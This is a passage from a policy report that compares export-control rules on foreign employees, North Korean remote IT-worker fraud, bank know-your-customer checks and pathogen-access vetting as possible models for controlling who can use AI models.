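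Scott did not challenge that decision or recommend bringing back the licences, but he complained that BIS relied on companies' internal controls without any programme to assess whether those controls worked. BIS replied that companies already vet employees and limit access, and that it holds workshops to educate them. Scott's argument is stronger, because a workshop can't show that a company's access limits are working. The chip decision is hard to reconcile with the June 2026 order, which at first barred Anthropic's own foreign employees of every nationality, including citizens of US allies.

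### Punishing a release

In 2023, a criminal violation of the dual-use rules carried up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Without a prosecution, BIS could impose a fine of $353,534 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

The best-known prosecution was under the arms rules. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on a US Air Force project to control drones in flight with plasma devices. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data without a licence. The university's export-control officer warned him before a trip to China in 2006 that the work was controlled, but he took project files with him. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. On appeal, Roth argued that the government had to prove he knew the data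 was on the list of controlled arms. The appeals court ruled in 2011 that the government had to prove only that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

Roth's university knew the students' identities and nationalities. Better identity documents would have changed nothing, because Roth had authorised access and chose to share it. The compliance officer did her job by warning him, but he could still open a file in front of a student.

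Companies more often pay a settlement. In 2024 Precision Castparts, which makes metal parts for aircraft, agreed to pay $3 million to settle State Department charges that it had released technical data to foreign employees without authorisation. The company had disclosed the releases itself. But most export enforcement has little to do with staff. Many of the administrative cases in BIS's report for fiscal 2025 are export bans on people convicted of smuggling guns or other goods. Most of the others concern goods that companies shipped abroad or aircraft that airlines flew to Russia.

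### Punishing an exclusion

An employer can also break the law by being too strict. US immigration law bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status against citizens, refugees, asylees and many green-card holders. The export rules use that law's definition of a protected person, so they never require an employer to keep technology from a refugee or asylee. Some employers have violated the discrimination law because they misunderstood whom the export rules cover or collected the wrong documents.

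General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay $365,000 in civil penalties after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export check with the check on whether new employees could legally work. This led the company to require green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work. The export check did not require the passport, because green-card holders are not foreign persons for that check, whatever passport they carry. The department advised employers to keep the two checks separate.

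The law firm Clifford Chance paid $132,000 in 2018 after it limited a document-review project involving arms data to US citizens, although other people were also eligible. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying for jobs and wrongly cited export law as the reason. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

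BIS has not always made it easier for employers to find out an employee's citizenship or immigration status. Its FAQs include a question from an employer who believes that anti-discrimination rules forbid asking employees about citizenship, and who wants to know how to get the information for a licence application. BIS answers that the information normally comes from a CV or a background check, but few CVs mention that the applicant has asylum.

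Employers have an incentive to exclude too many people. An employer that lets in the wrong person risks a large fine and possibly a prison sentence for the manager responsible, while wrongly excluding a refugee risks a smaller fine, and only if someone complains. The discrimination law generally doesn't protect people on temporary work visas from rejection over their citizenship status. An employer that doesn't want to wait for a licence can hire someone else, and nobody counts the rejected engineer among the people the rule shut out.

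### Could an AI company do this?

An AI company could apply the deemed-export rule to its own staff. It has their names, managers and accounts, and it already controls who can open which files. It could keep the model weights and training code on systems that only US persons and licensed colleagues can reach, and limit meetings about them to the same people. The camera company does roughly the same with its drawings.

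A company could start with the employment form that every new US employee fills in, which separates citizens and green-card holders from other people authorised to work. That last group includes refugees and asylees, whom the rule exempts, as well as people on work visas. To avoid cutting off exempt employees, the company would need to ask a few more questions in a separate export check that follows the Justice Department's advice. Anthropic could probably have sorted its own employees this way within days.

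Licensing would disrupt an AI company more than the camera company, which can move an engineer to an uncontrolled product for two months. An AI company may have most of its researchers working on one model and its successors, so an employee without a licence might have little left to do. Officials gave a similar reason for sparing chip companies.

Customers that are employers could do some of the screening by checking their own staff. The developer would then rely on the customer's internal controls, as BIS does with chip companies, and would need a way to test them. Audits and access records would help for a model with 100 customers. Even then, an approved employee could do what Roth did and share the answers with an unapproved colleague.

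Classification, the first step, is also much harder with a hosted model. An employer classifies specific drawings and files and then restricts them, but a model produces new text for each request, so nobody can classify its answers in advance. The developer would have to treat the entire model as controlled or use a classifier to screen requests and answers as they arrive. If the classifier worked well, the developer could block dangerous answers without knowing the user's nationality.

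Requiring individual licences for the general public would overwhelm BIS, the agency that issues them. If 1% of the roughly 2 million foreign students and scholars who received visas in 2019 had needed a licence to use one model, BIS would have received about 20,000 applications. That is more than 20 times the number of deemed-export applications it processed in 2021 and about two thirds of all the applications it processed in 2025.

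## North Korean workers who passed employers' identity checks

The deemed-export rules depend on employers knowing who their employees are. For years, North Korean IT workers have held remote jobs at US companies under the names of real Americans, with paid helpers in the United States. In at least one case, someone overseas used such a job to access export-controlled files at a defence contractor.

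### How the scheme works

North Korea has thousands of state-controlled remote IT workers, and its government keeps an estimated 85% to 90% of their earnings, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). Fortune reports that many live in groups of four or five in China or Russia.

A worker applies for a remote job while posing as an American. The company checks the applicant's documents, holds video interviews and sends a laptop to a US address. A helper, whom investigators call a facilitator, keeps the laptop online at home while the worker operates it from abroad. Police and prosecutors call a home that hosts several of these laptops a laptop farm. Some facilitators also set up shell companies to receive and forward the wages. The employer therefore sees an American name and a US address, bank account and internet connection,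 all of which can be real.

### The main prosecutions

Christina Chapman hosted more than 90 company laptops at her home in Arizona and shipped 49 devices overseas, according to Particle News, a news aggregator that summarised the official announcement. She was sentenced to 102 months in prison, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Chapman charged the North Koreans $176,850 for her help, according to Fortune (2025), or about $570 for each company they deceived.

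On June 30, 2025, the Justice Department announced a coordinated action against several such schemes. Investigators had searched 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers, 29 financial accounts and 21 fraudulent websites. The largest case involved Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey, who later pleaded guilty. They and four other US facilitators received nearly $700,000, or less than $7,000 for each defrauded company. The companies lost at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

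In the newest case, the Justice Department (2026) announced charges in Ohio in October 2026 against 14 people, including two Americans whom police had arrested. In September, the FBI had taken action at more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. The department did not answer when Greig (2026) asked whether the Texas searches and the arrests were connected (*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*).

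| Case | Period | American identities | Companies | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | October 2020 to October 2023 | 68 | 309 US, 2 foreign | Over $17 million | 102 months in prison |
| Wang and Wang | 2021 to October 2024 | At least 80 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Ohio indictment | 2019 to July 2025 | Not given | Over 70 | About $3 million | Charges only |

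Prosecutors have mostly punished the American helpers. The other eight defendants in the Wang case were still at large in April 2026, and ten of the 14 people charged in Ohio are based in China. The FBI finds that North Korean workers look for Americans under financial stress, so helpers are fairly easy to replace. Researchers expected the disruption from the Texas searches to be brief, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

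### How many got through

These cases include only detected schemes. The three schemes in the table brought in about $25 million over several years, while Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites an estimate of $800 million a year for all schemes. Either prosecutors have pursued only a small part of the business or the estimate is too high. Some of the gap also comes from workers who took jobs in other countries.

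The trend is equally uncertain. The security firm CrowdStrike counted a 220% rise in infiltrations over 12 months (Gerut, 2025, *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months*). But CrowdStrike can count only the infiltrations it finds, so the rise may partly reflect better detection. The company also sells detection services, so it may benefit from reporting a rise.

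The number of failed attempts would help more, but only a partial count exists. One worker sent about 5,000 job applications in a year, and a network of at least 20 people sent at least 160,000, according to State of the Nation Now (2026), a blog that relays findings from the security firm Nisos and the FBI. If one application in 1,000 had led to a job, that network would have gotten at least 160 jobs. Most of the rejected applications probably failed for ordinary reasons, such as losing to a better candidate, so even a full count wouldn't show how often identity checks had worked.

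### Export-controlled files at a defence contractor

The Wang scheme deceived, among other companies, a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between about January 19 and April 2, 2024, an overseas member of the scheme remotely used a company laptop to open files containing technical data. The stolen material included information marked as controlled under the arms rules.

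The markings suggest that the contractor had already done the difficult work of classifying its data. It presumably believed it was giving access to an American, since the scheme used the stolen identities of US persons. The rule would therefore have delayed an honest Canadian engineer on a work visa, who would have declared a foreign citizenship and waited for authorisation, while letting in an impostor working for North Korea.

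The Justice Department has not announced how much data was involved or where it ended up. The Wangs pleaded guilty to conspiracies to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit identity theft. Neither pleaded guilty to an export offence, so the public record of the breach is brief. But the department repeated its account of the breach after both guilty pleas, which makes that account more reliable than the original allegation.

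In June 2025 a senior FBI official said that the schemes had affected at least one government contractor and that others might be at risk, according to Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025). According to Greig, the FBI has since warned that North Korean workers want identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a security clearance. At least one serving US soldier has gone to prison for letting them use his identity. A clearance investigation examines the owner of the identity, so it offers little protection when the owner lets somebody else do the work.

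### Why the checks passed

Most of these workers used the identity of a real American. Background checks made the deception more convincing, because employers checked that American's record and found nothing wrong.

KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff in security, hired a North Korean worker who used a real Social Security number and a stock photograph altered with AI, according to the security company Cyberleaf. The identity check failed at its last step because nobody reliably matched the applicant's face to the owner of the number. Carefully comparing that face with a photograph of the owner from an official source might have caught the impostor.

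Comparing an applicant with their identity documents is useless when the documents' real owner cooperates. The FBI now finds North Korean workers paying Americans to appear on camera, sit through job interviews, and even provide fingerprints and urine samples. Every check can then be accurate, because the person taking it is the person in the documents, but someone else does the job afterwards.

Video interviews are also weak checks because the interviewer has usually never met the applicant. Even knowing the person may not be enough to detect an impostor. In a separate North Korean scheme to steal cryptocurrency, hackers played recorded webcam footage of earlier victims to people who knew them, according to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026).

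Employers can't always rely on an employee's recommendation either. Prosecutors in Georgia allege that a Serbian cryptocurrency company hired a North Korean under a false identity, then hired a second North Korean on the first one's recommendation.

### What exposed the workers

Most of the documented discoveries came after the company had hired the worker, from watching behaviour rather than rechecking documents. At KnowBe4, the security team noticed unusual activity on the new employee's laptop and called to ask about it. The worker claimed to be following a guide to fixing a router, but this did not match the logs. KnowBe4 said it lost no data, according to Cyber Daily.

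Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes an investigation of three suspected workers. The security firm began with their use of VPNs, which many honest employees also use. It then found that less than half of each worker's activity fell within expected business hours, and that activity peaked at 9 a.m. North Korean time. Two of the workers also had photographs of identity papers in their cloud storage, including a Chinese passport. The timing was weak evidence alone, since that hour is also within business hours in China and Australia, but it was stronger when combined with the papers.

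Employers can't rely on poor work to reveal an operative. A suspected operative known as Jo usually started by 5 a.m. Eastern time and often worked six days a week, according to NBC News' *He was a perfect hire* (2026). Jo's employer and Nisos eventually monitored Jo at work to gather evidence.

Detection times are available for only a few cases, and they vary widely. KnowBe4 caught its impostor while the person was still a new hire. At the defence contractor, the intruder had access for about ten weeks. In the Georgia case, an Atlanta blockchain company hired one of the accused in about December 2020, and that person allegedly stole about $740,000 some 15 months later, in March 2022. The person who joined the Serbian company in May 2021 allegedly stole about $175,000 after nine months. These last two intervals end at the alleged theft, which the employers may have discovered later. Undiscovered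 workers have no detection time, so the true average is probably longer than these examples suggest.

### Using AI to win and keep the jobs

Anthropic (2025) reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to invent professional histories, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and get help during coding tests. About 61% of their activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was other programming and 10% was interview preparation. Anthropic judged about 80% of their use to be consistent with already having a job, so they mostly used Claude to keep jobs.

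Anthropic concluded that these workers could not write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. In its view, AI had removed a limit on the scheme, because North Korea previously had to train each worker for years. Anthropic could see the workers' requests but could not test their unaided skills, and many competent programmers now give routine work to AI. In the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), the United States and ten other countries wrote that the workers often have high-level IT skills. Each description could be accurate for some of the workers. AI probably lets North Korea use less skilled people and lets skilled ones hold more jobs, but Anthropic's accounts are too selective a sample to show how common either is.

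The same alert lists awkward, machine-translated profiles as a warning sign, but adds that language models can now write convincing ones. Bad English is therefore a much less reliable way for employers to spot impostors.

Anthropic found these accounts through public reporting on the scheme, and more through information shared by private partners, rather than by checking who its users were. It banned the accounts and improved its tools for matching known signs of the scheme to activity on Claude, but it did not publish the number of accounts or say whether the same people came back.

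### What stronger checks changed

The FBI says that E-Verify (the government's online check of a person's right to work), a passport requirement, several forms of identification and live verification can all "raise friction", but it has not published figures on how many impostors each one stops. The evidence on how the North Koreans adapted is better. They increasingly use facilitators, which the FBI attributes to better detection by companies and pressure from law enforcement.

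The workers also now prefer more laptop farms with fewer machines in each, according to the FBI. Chapman hosted more than 90 laptops in one house over three years, while the June 2025 searches found an average of between six and seven per site and the Texas operation found fewer than five devices per home. These figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the FBI's observation. With smaller farms, each raid removes fewer jobs, but North Korea has to recruit and pay more helpers.

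Checking a device's location does little against a laptop farm, because the laptop really is in the United States. Hardware keys have a similar weakness if the employer mails the key to the house where the laptop is kept, but they would still stop a worker who had only a stolen password. The published cases don't measure either effect.

Meeting applicants in person should be harder to defeat. In January 2025 the FBI (2025) advised companies to do as much hiring and onboarding as possible face to face. In July 2026 the eleven governments recommended in-person interviews, but warned in the same alert that hired proxies were increasingly likely to meet employers in person. A single meeting makes the deception harder because the proxy has to travel and risk being recognised. Regular attendance would make it much harder because the proxy would have to be able to do the job, but few companies that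 hire remotely would accept that requirement.

Tighter screening also hurts honest applicants. The FBI warns of an unusually high risk of false positives and advises against relying solely on lists of suspect names, which may block Americans whose identities the workers stole. It recommends combining several weak signals and continuing to verify identity throughout employment. An earlier FBI advisory suggested that people lock their records in E-Verify to prevent misuse. Locking can protect victims of identity theft, but Americans who rent out their identities have no reason to do it.

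An AI developer could also follow the recommendation to keep checking, but it would have less information than these employers. It does not meet with its users or issue them laptops, and it often can't know what hours they should be working. If it verified a passport and a face only once, a real American could pass the check and somebody else could then use the account, as happened to these employers.

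## Customer checks at banks

US banks must identify a customer before opening an account and monitor the account for as long as it stays open. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed copying this system, called customer due diligence or know-your-customer (KYC), for AI. The system addresses a problem that employers failed to catch in the North Korean cases, where the person who passed the check was not the person who later did the work.

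### What the rules require

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes the main rules. Its *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) lists four elements: identifying the customer, identifying the people who own a client company, working out what the account is for so that the bank can rate the risk, and monitoring the account and reporting suspicious transactions.

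A bank collects an individual customer's name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, or a passport number if the customer is foreign. It then checks these against a document or another source.

A company could hide the person who controls the money, so the bank also has to identify its "beneficial owners". According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), these are the people who own at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it. In an example from the guidance, Betty owns 20% of a company through one firm and 16⅔% through another, for a total of 36⅔%. The bank must identify her, but not Carl, who owns only 16⅔%. If five partners each owned 20%, the bank would only have to identify one person who runs the company.

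The bank doesn't have to investigate who owns the company. It may rely on what the company's representative says unless it knows of a reason not to, and it may accept a photocopy of an absent owner's driver's licence. The rule forbids a company from naming a stand-in, but the company fills in the form itself, so one that wants to hide its owner can name a stand-in anyway. Banks had hoped to check the answers against a federal database of company owners. According to Sanneh (2026), *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*, they lost that possibility in August 2026, when FinCEN permanently exempted US businesses from reporting their owners.

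The bank then rates the customer's risk. A café that deposits a few thousand dollars in cash each week needs less attention than a new trading company that wires money to 20 countries. Regulators call this the risk-based approach, which is supposed to direct a bank's effort to the customers most likely to be criminals.

The bank can also compare later activity with the description of expected business. If the café starts receiving large transfers from abroad, software should flag them and an employee should investigate. If the bank remains suspicious, it files a confidential report with FinCEN, normally within 30 days, and is not allowed to tell the customer. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, including who made them, even if they don't look suspicious.

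### Shopping for an anonymous company

Before approaching banks, a criminal can buy a shell company, which has no real business but can hold a bank account in its own name. In *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman describe how they tested how easily someone could get one without proving their identity. They invented 21 customers and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 company-formation firms in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

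The low-risk customers came from small, rich countries with little corruption. A second group came from West Africa or Central Asia and worked in government procurement, which should have suggested a risk of bribery. A third group were citizens of countries associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for certified identity documents, and 22% did not ask for any documents at all. Counting unanswered emails too, 8.4% of requests produced an offer of an anonymous company, so a customer would need to approach about 12 firms to get one. The number depended surprisingly little on who was asking:

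| Customer | Approaches needed outside the US | Approaches needed in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 11.5 | 9 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism-financing risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |

Firms were more careful with the customer who appeared to finance terrorism, but even that customer would have needed to send fewer than 20 emails to succeed. The corruption profile hardly changed how firms responded.

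Of the firms that replied, 41.5% of those in the United States asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5% of those elsewhere. Firms in tax havens such as the Cayman Islands and Jersey followed the rules more often than firms in Britain or the United States. Quoting the international rules to firms generally had no effect, but telling American firms that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, enforced the rules raised the number of approaches needed from 9.5 to 13.2. This may be because the firms cared more about who enforced the rules, when they knew the enforcer, than about the rules themselves.

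A country's laws were also a poor guide to what its firms did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared firms' answers with the grades countries received from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets the standards. The grades explained less than 4% of the variation in firms' behaviour for the rule on identifying company owners, and almost none for the two rules on customer checks.

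### Asking banks for an account

The same researchers later tested banks, this time using companies they had registered. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes 12 companies in places with different reputations. Those in Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk comparison. Companies in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled corruption, those in the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles signalled tax evasion, and a trust and a planned company in Pakistan signalled terrorist financing.

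The researchers emailed about 5,000 banks three times each, at least three months apart. They randomly varied the company, its stated revenue and the wording. Some emails mentioned penalties for breaking the rules, and others said that the owner wanted to remain anonymous. They recorded whether the bank replied, whether it offered an account, and whether it asked for proof of the real owner's identity.

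*Behavioral Institutionalism*, a conference draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports that banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 requests, or 22.7%. Most of the silence was probably not an attempt to screen out suspicious senders, because about 75% of the banks also did not answer a harmless enquiry the researchers had sent earlier.

Banks replied less often and refused more often when the company was linked to Pakistan or its owner demanded secrecy. Because banks turned more of these customers away, they asked fewer of them for the owner's documents. Banks also asked companies from tax havens for these documents less often, which is the opposite of what the risk-based approach requires. Stated revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference.

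The draft describes banks as remarkably insensitive to risk, but the abstract of the later version, reproduced with the data by Findley and colleagues, calls them "moderately responsive to risk" and the effects small. In their summary of the published article, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) still conclude that the rules don't work. That goes somewhat too far, because the experiment measured only what banks wrote in emails. A bank that asked for too little in its first reply might have asked for more before opening the account, or noticed a problem afterwards.

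The experiment is more convincing about how banks decide. Findley and colleagues suggest that bank employees follow standard routines, which work much better for a fixed checklist than for judging each customer. A bank that follows a checklist can still verify the wrong person. In about a third of the replies asking for identity documents, the bank did not specify that they had to belong to the company's owner, so a hired representative's passport might have been enough.

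### TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the rules on monitoring and reporting. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, without automatic monitoring, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The bank had deliberately excluded domestic electronic transfers, most cheques and many other kinds of transaction. From at least 2014 until late 2022, it added no new patterns for its monitoring software to look for, even though it was introducing new services.

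Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. One deposited large amounts of cash into accounts held in other people's names and processed more than $470 million. Its operators gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, about 12 cents for every $1,000 they moved. In another, a jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before TD reported it.

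The third scheme laundered about $39 million by depositing money in the United States and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia. Five TD employees helped by issuing dozens of cards. A prosecutor alleged that one network's withdrawals were 40 to 50 times the daily limit for a personal account.

Many of these transactions looked suspicious even without information about the customer's real identity. A better passport check would not have helped, because TD employees took gifts from the customer and the bank's software did not check most transactions. TD was also slow to act on what it did notice, and more than $5 billion moved through accounts after it had decided to close them.

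Regulators and TD's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's monitoring, but senior executives kept the budget flat as profits and risks grew. The programme still looked adequate on paper. FinCEN (2026) has since proposed assessing separately whether a bank has designed a sound programme and whether it runs the programme properly.

TD Bank's criminal penalty was almost $1.89 billion, and the total across agencies was about $3.1 billion (Fortune, *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering*, 2024). The bank also accepted an outside monitor for three years and a $434 billion limit on its US banks' assets (Axios, *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case*, 2024). Two former mid-level employees received prison sentences in July 2026 (Ni, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*, 2026). The bank was still repairing its controls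 in December 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank*, 2026).

Other large banks besides TD have had weak controls. In autumn 2026 regulators fined American Express $350 million for allegedly failing to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. Bank of America reached a $1.2 billion deal with the Treasury over its own failures. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* argues that banks need proper oversight of their monitoring software and in-house investigators with real authority. Some of these lapses may predate TD's plea, so these cases don't show whether TD's punishment deterred other banks.

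### Forged, invented and borrowed identities

Banks also face applicants who use AI to get through the first check. In November 2024 FinCEN warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, including identity documents that criminals had altered or generated with AI. Banks often found these by rechecking the documents of customers they had already accepted. FinCEN did not say how many fakes went unnoticed, and banks could not have reported those.

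A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine Social Security number and a made-up name. This makes it harder to notice, because there may be no single victim who would recognise the account as fraudulent. If the fraudster pays small bills for a year or two, the invented person builds a credit history, which makes the next check easier to pass.

Money mules let criminals move money through their accounts, either for a fee or because someone has deceived them. Like the Americans who helped North Korean workers, they have genuine documents, so identity proofing can't detect them. A bank's best chance of finding a mule is to notice that someone with a modest salary keeps receiving large sums and forwarding them within hours.

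### Benefits, costs and lawful customers

People disagree about whether this work stops much crime. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, argued in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the worldwide system reduces criminals' finances by less than 0.1%. He also estimated that compliance costs more than 100 times as much as governments recover from criminals.

These estimates depend on guesses about the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can count directly. But even if they were wrong by a factor of five, the effect would still be below 1%, so this uncertainty alone doesn't show that the checks work well. A stronger objection is that money recovered is a poor measure of what the checks achieve. It doesn't count fraudsters who give up because no bank will open an account for them, or those whom the police catch after the money is gone.

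There is some evidence that customer checks both deter money laundering and move it to banks with weaker checks. TD's employees called their bank an "easy target", and prosecutors said it became the bank of choice for several laundering networks. If every bank had been equally easy to use, the networks would have had less reason to favour TD, so the checks elsewhere were probably an obstacle. But the networks still found a bank, so the checks moved some of the crime instead of preventing it.

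There is a stronger case that the records help investigators. In a 2020 report, the Government Accountability Office found that more than 72% of staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey didn't measure how many cases would have failed without the reports. FinCEN also calls ownership information highly valuable to investigators, though it runs the system and has an interest in defending it. Pol's estimate is a fair criticism of how little money governments recover, but it can't show that the checks are nearly useless.

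The same report found that 11 banks' direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. The three smallest banks spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, while the three largest each spent less than 1%. Similar rules for AI would probably also cost small developers proportionally more, because they would need to buy or build the same basic tools for fewer customers.

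Customer checks can also shut out lawful customers. A bank can lower its risk by closing the accounts of everyone in a troublesome category, which regulators call de-risking. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the border with Mexico had closed some accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. Some of those customers were presumably criminals, but others may have run ordinary businesses that handled a lot of cash, and the banks had little reason to spend money telling them apart.

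The US government now wants banks to look more closely at immigration status. On November 17, 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule confirming that banks may ask about the immigration status and work authorisation of a company's owners when other risk factors justify it. Under the proposal, banks could also no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of an owner's Social Security number, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The tax authorities issue these taxpayer numbers to people who must file a US tax return but can't get a Social Security number, including some foreigners who live abroad.

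The FDIC (2026), which supervises many banks, welcomed the proposal, saying it would give banks more flexibility to focus on serious threats. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises banks, recommends caution because future administrations or state authorities may examine why a bank asked. A bank that wants to avoid the question could turn down business owners who seem likely to be immigrants. Comments on the proposal are due by January 19, 2027.

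### Extending the checks to cloud computing

Several proposals would require companies that rent out the computers used to train AI to check their customers, as banks do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that the US government require these companies to identify customers who use more than a certain amount of computing power. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the threshold as technology changed and persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

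A high threshold would spare providers one of the banks' biggest problems, which is having to run millions of people through a checklist. Few customers can afford to train a leading model, so a provider could study each of them closely. Unlike a seller of chips, the provider could also suspend a customer later. But a customer might divide its work among several providers and stay below the threshold at each one. Banks watch for customers who split up cash deposits in a similar way, and they can do so partly because they all report to the same agency.

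In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar checks for cloud companies. The companies would have to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' transactions that could result in the training of certain large AI models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security compared the proposal with know-your-customer rules in other industries. The proposal also covered cloud companies' foreign resellers, which could otherwise hide the final customer.

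A provider has to ask every customer where they are from to find out who is foreign, so in practice a rule for foreign customers affects everyone. The rule would probably not have covered ordinary users of a hosted model, because they send questions but don't rent servers. It might have identified a Chinese company training its own model on American computers, but not the same company's employees using Claude.

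The Commerce Department is not known to have finished the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. No such customer checks were in place to carry out the department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

### What banks have and AI developers lack

AI developers have copied parts of the banks' system voluntarily, including identity checks on some Claude users and the vetting of people who want models for cybersecurity work. Most of what surrounds those checks at a bank is missing:

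| | US bank | US AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to identify customers | Set by law, with penalties | Mostly the developer's own policy |
| Names to check against | Sanctions lists and names from investigators | Sanctions lists and whatever other companies share |
| Where to report suspicion | FinCEN, in confidence | No general channel |
| Who inspects the checks | Government examiners and independent testers | Mostly whoever the developer invites |
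| What it can observe | Amounts, dates and parties | The text of requests and answers |

AI developers' lack of a reporting channel like the one banks have may matter most. When a bank reports a customer, investigators can combine its report with those of other banks. US law also protects banks that share suspicions about money laundering with each other. A person banned by one AI developer can try another, which may not know about the ban. Anthropic's private partners and its promise to report malicious activity to the government help, but such arrangements depend on individual companies' promises and contacts.

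Examiners are useful but slow. They criticised TD's monitoring for years before prosecutors punished the bank, and an AI model can become obsolete in less time. A government that wanted to inspect developers' checks would need staff who could test those checks directly, for instance by applying for access under false identities, as Findley and colleagues did with company-formation firms.

Developers have an advantage over banks in monitoring customers, because they can read a request and often tell whether it is about a virus, while a bank that sees a $9,000 transfer usually has to guess what it paid for. But if developers watched customers as closely as banks do, they would intrude much further into people's private lives than bank monitoring does, since people tell chatbots things that never appear on a bank statement.

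## Vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens

The US select agent programme, which controls who may handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, vets people under unusually favourable conditions. It covers fewer than 9,000 people, whereas bank checks cover millions of customers. The programme has run since 2003, and each person has to pass an FBI records check and belong to an organisation that is responsible for them.

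### Registering a laboratory

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates "select agents and toxins" such as the Ebola virus, the bacterium that causes anthrax, and ricin. According to the programme's 2024 annual report, an organisation that wants to keep any of these materials must list them, name everyone who will have access, describe the work and say where it will happen. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate of registration. The organisation then needs approval to add a room or change the aim of a project, and must usually renew its registration every three years.

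At the end of 2024, 230 organisations held registrations. About a third were universities, and most of the rest were public laboratories or companies. Officials carried out 196 inspections that year and neither suspended nor revoked any registration. Registration can be slow. One of the seven organisations that officials approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

### The FBI check

A person can apply for access only after a registered organisation has identified them as having a legitimate need for it, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. The applicant then sends the FBI a form and a set of fingerprints.

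*Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview*, by the FBI analysts Walker and Cassidy (2024), describes the next steps. Analysts search criminal, immigration and terrorism records, military and veterans' mental health records, Canadian police data and classified FBI files. The FBI then reports whether the applicant is a "restricted person", and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture grants or denies access. Some of the Americans who helped North Korean workers supplied fingerprints for them, but a helper who did that in this vetting process would also have to do the laboratory work in person.

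U.S. Code's *Title 18* defines a restricted person. The definition covers:

- anyone under indictment for, or with a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- foreigners who are in the United States unlawfully
- anyone with a past commitment to a mental institution, or whom an authority has formally judged mentally "defective"
- anyone with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
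- members and agents of terrorist organisations
- nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as repeated supporters of terrorism, unless they hold a green card, and anyone acting for those governments

A restricted person who knowingly possesses a select agent that the law covers faces up to 10 years in prison.

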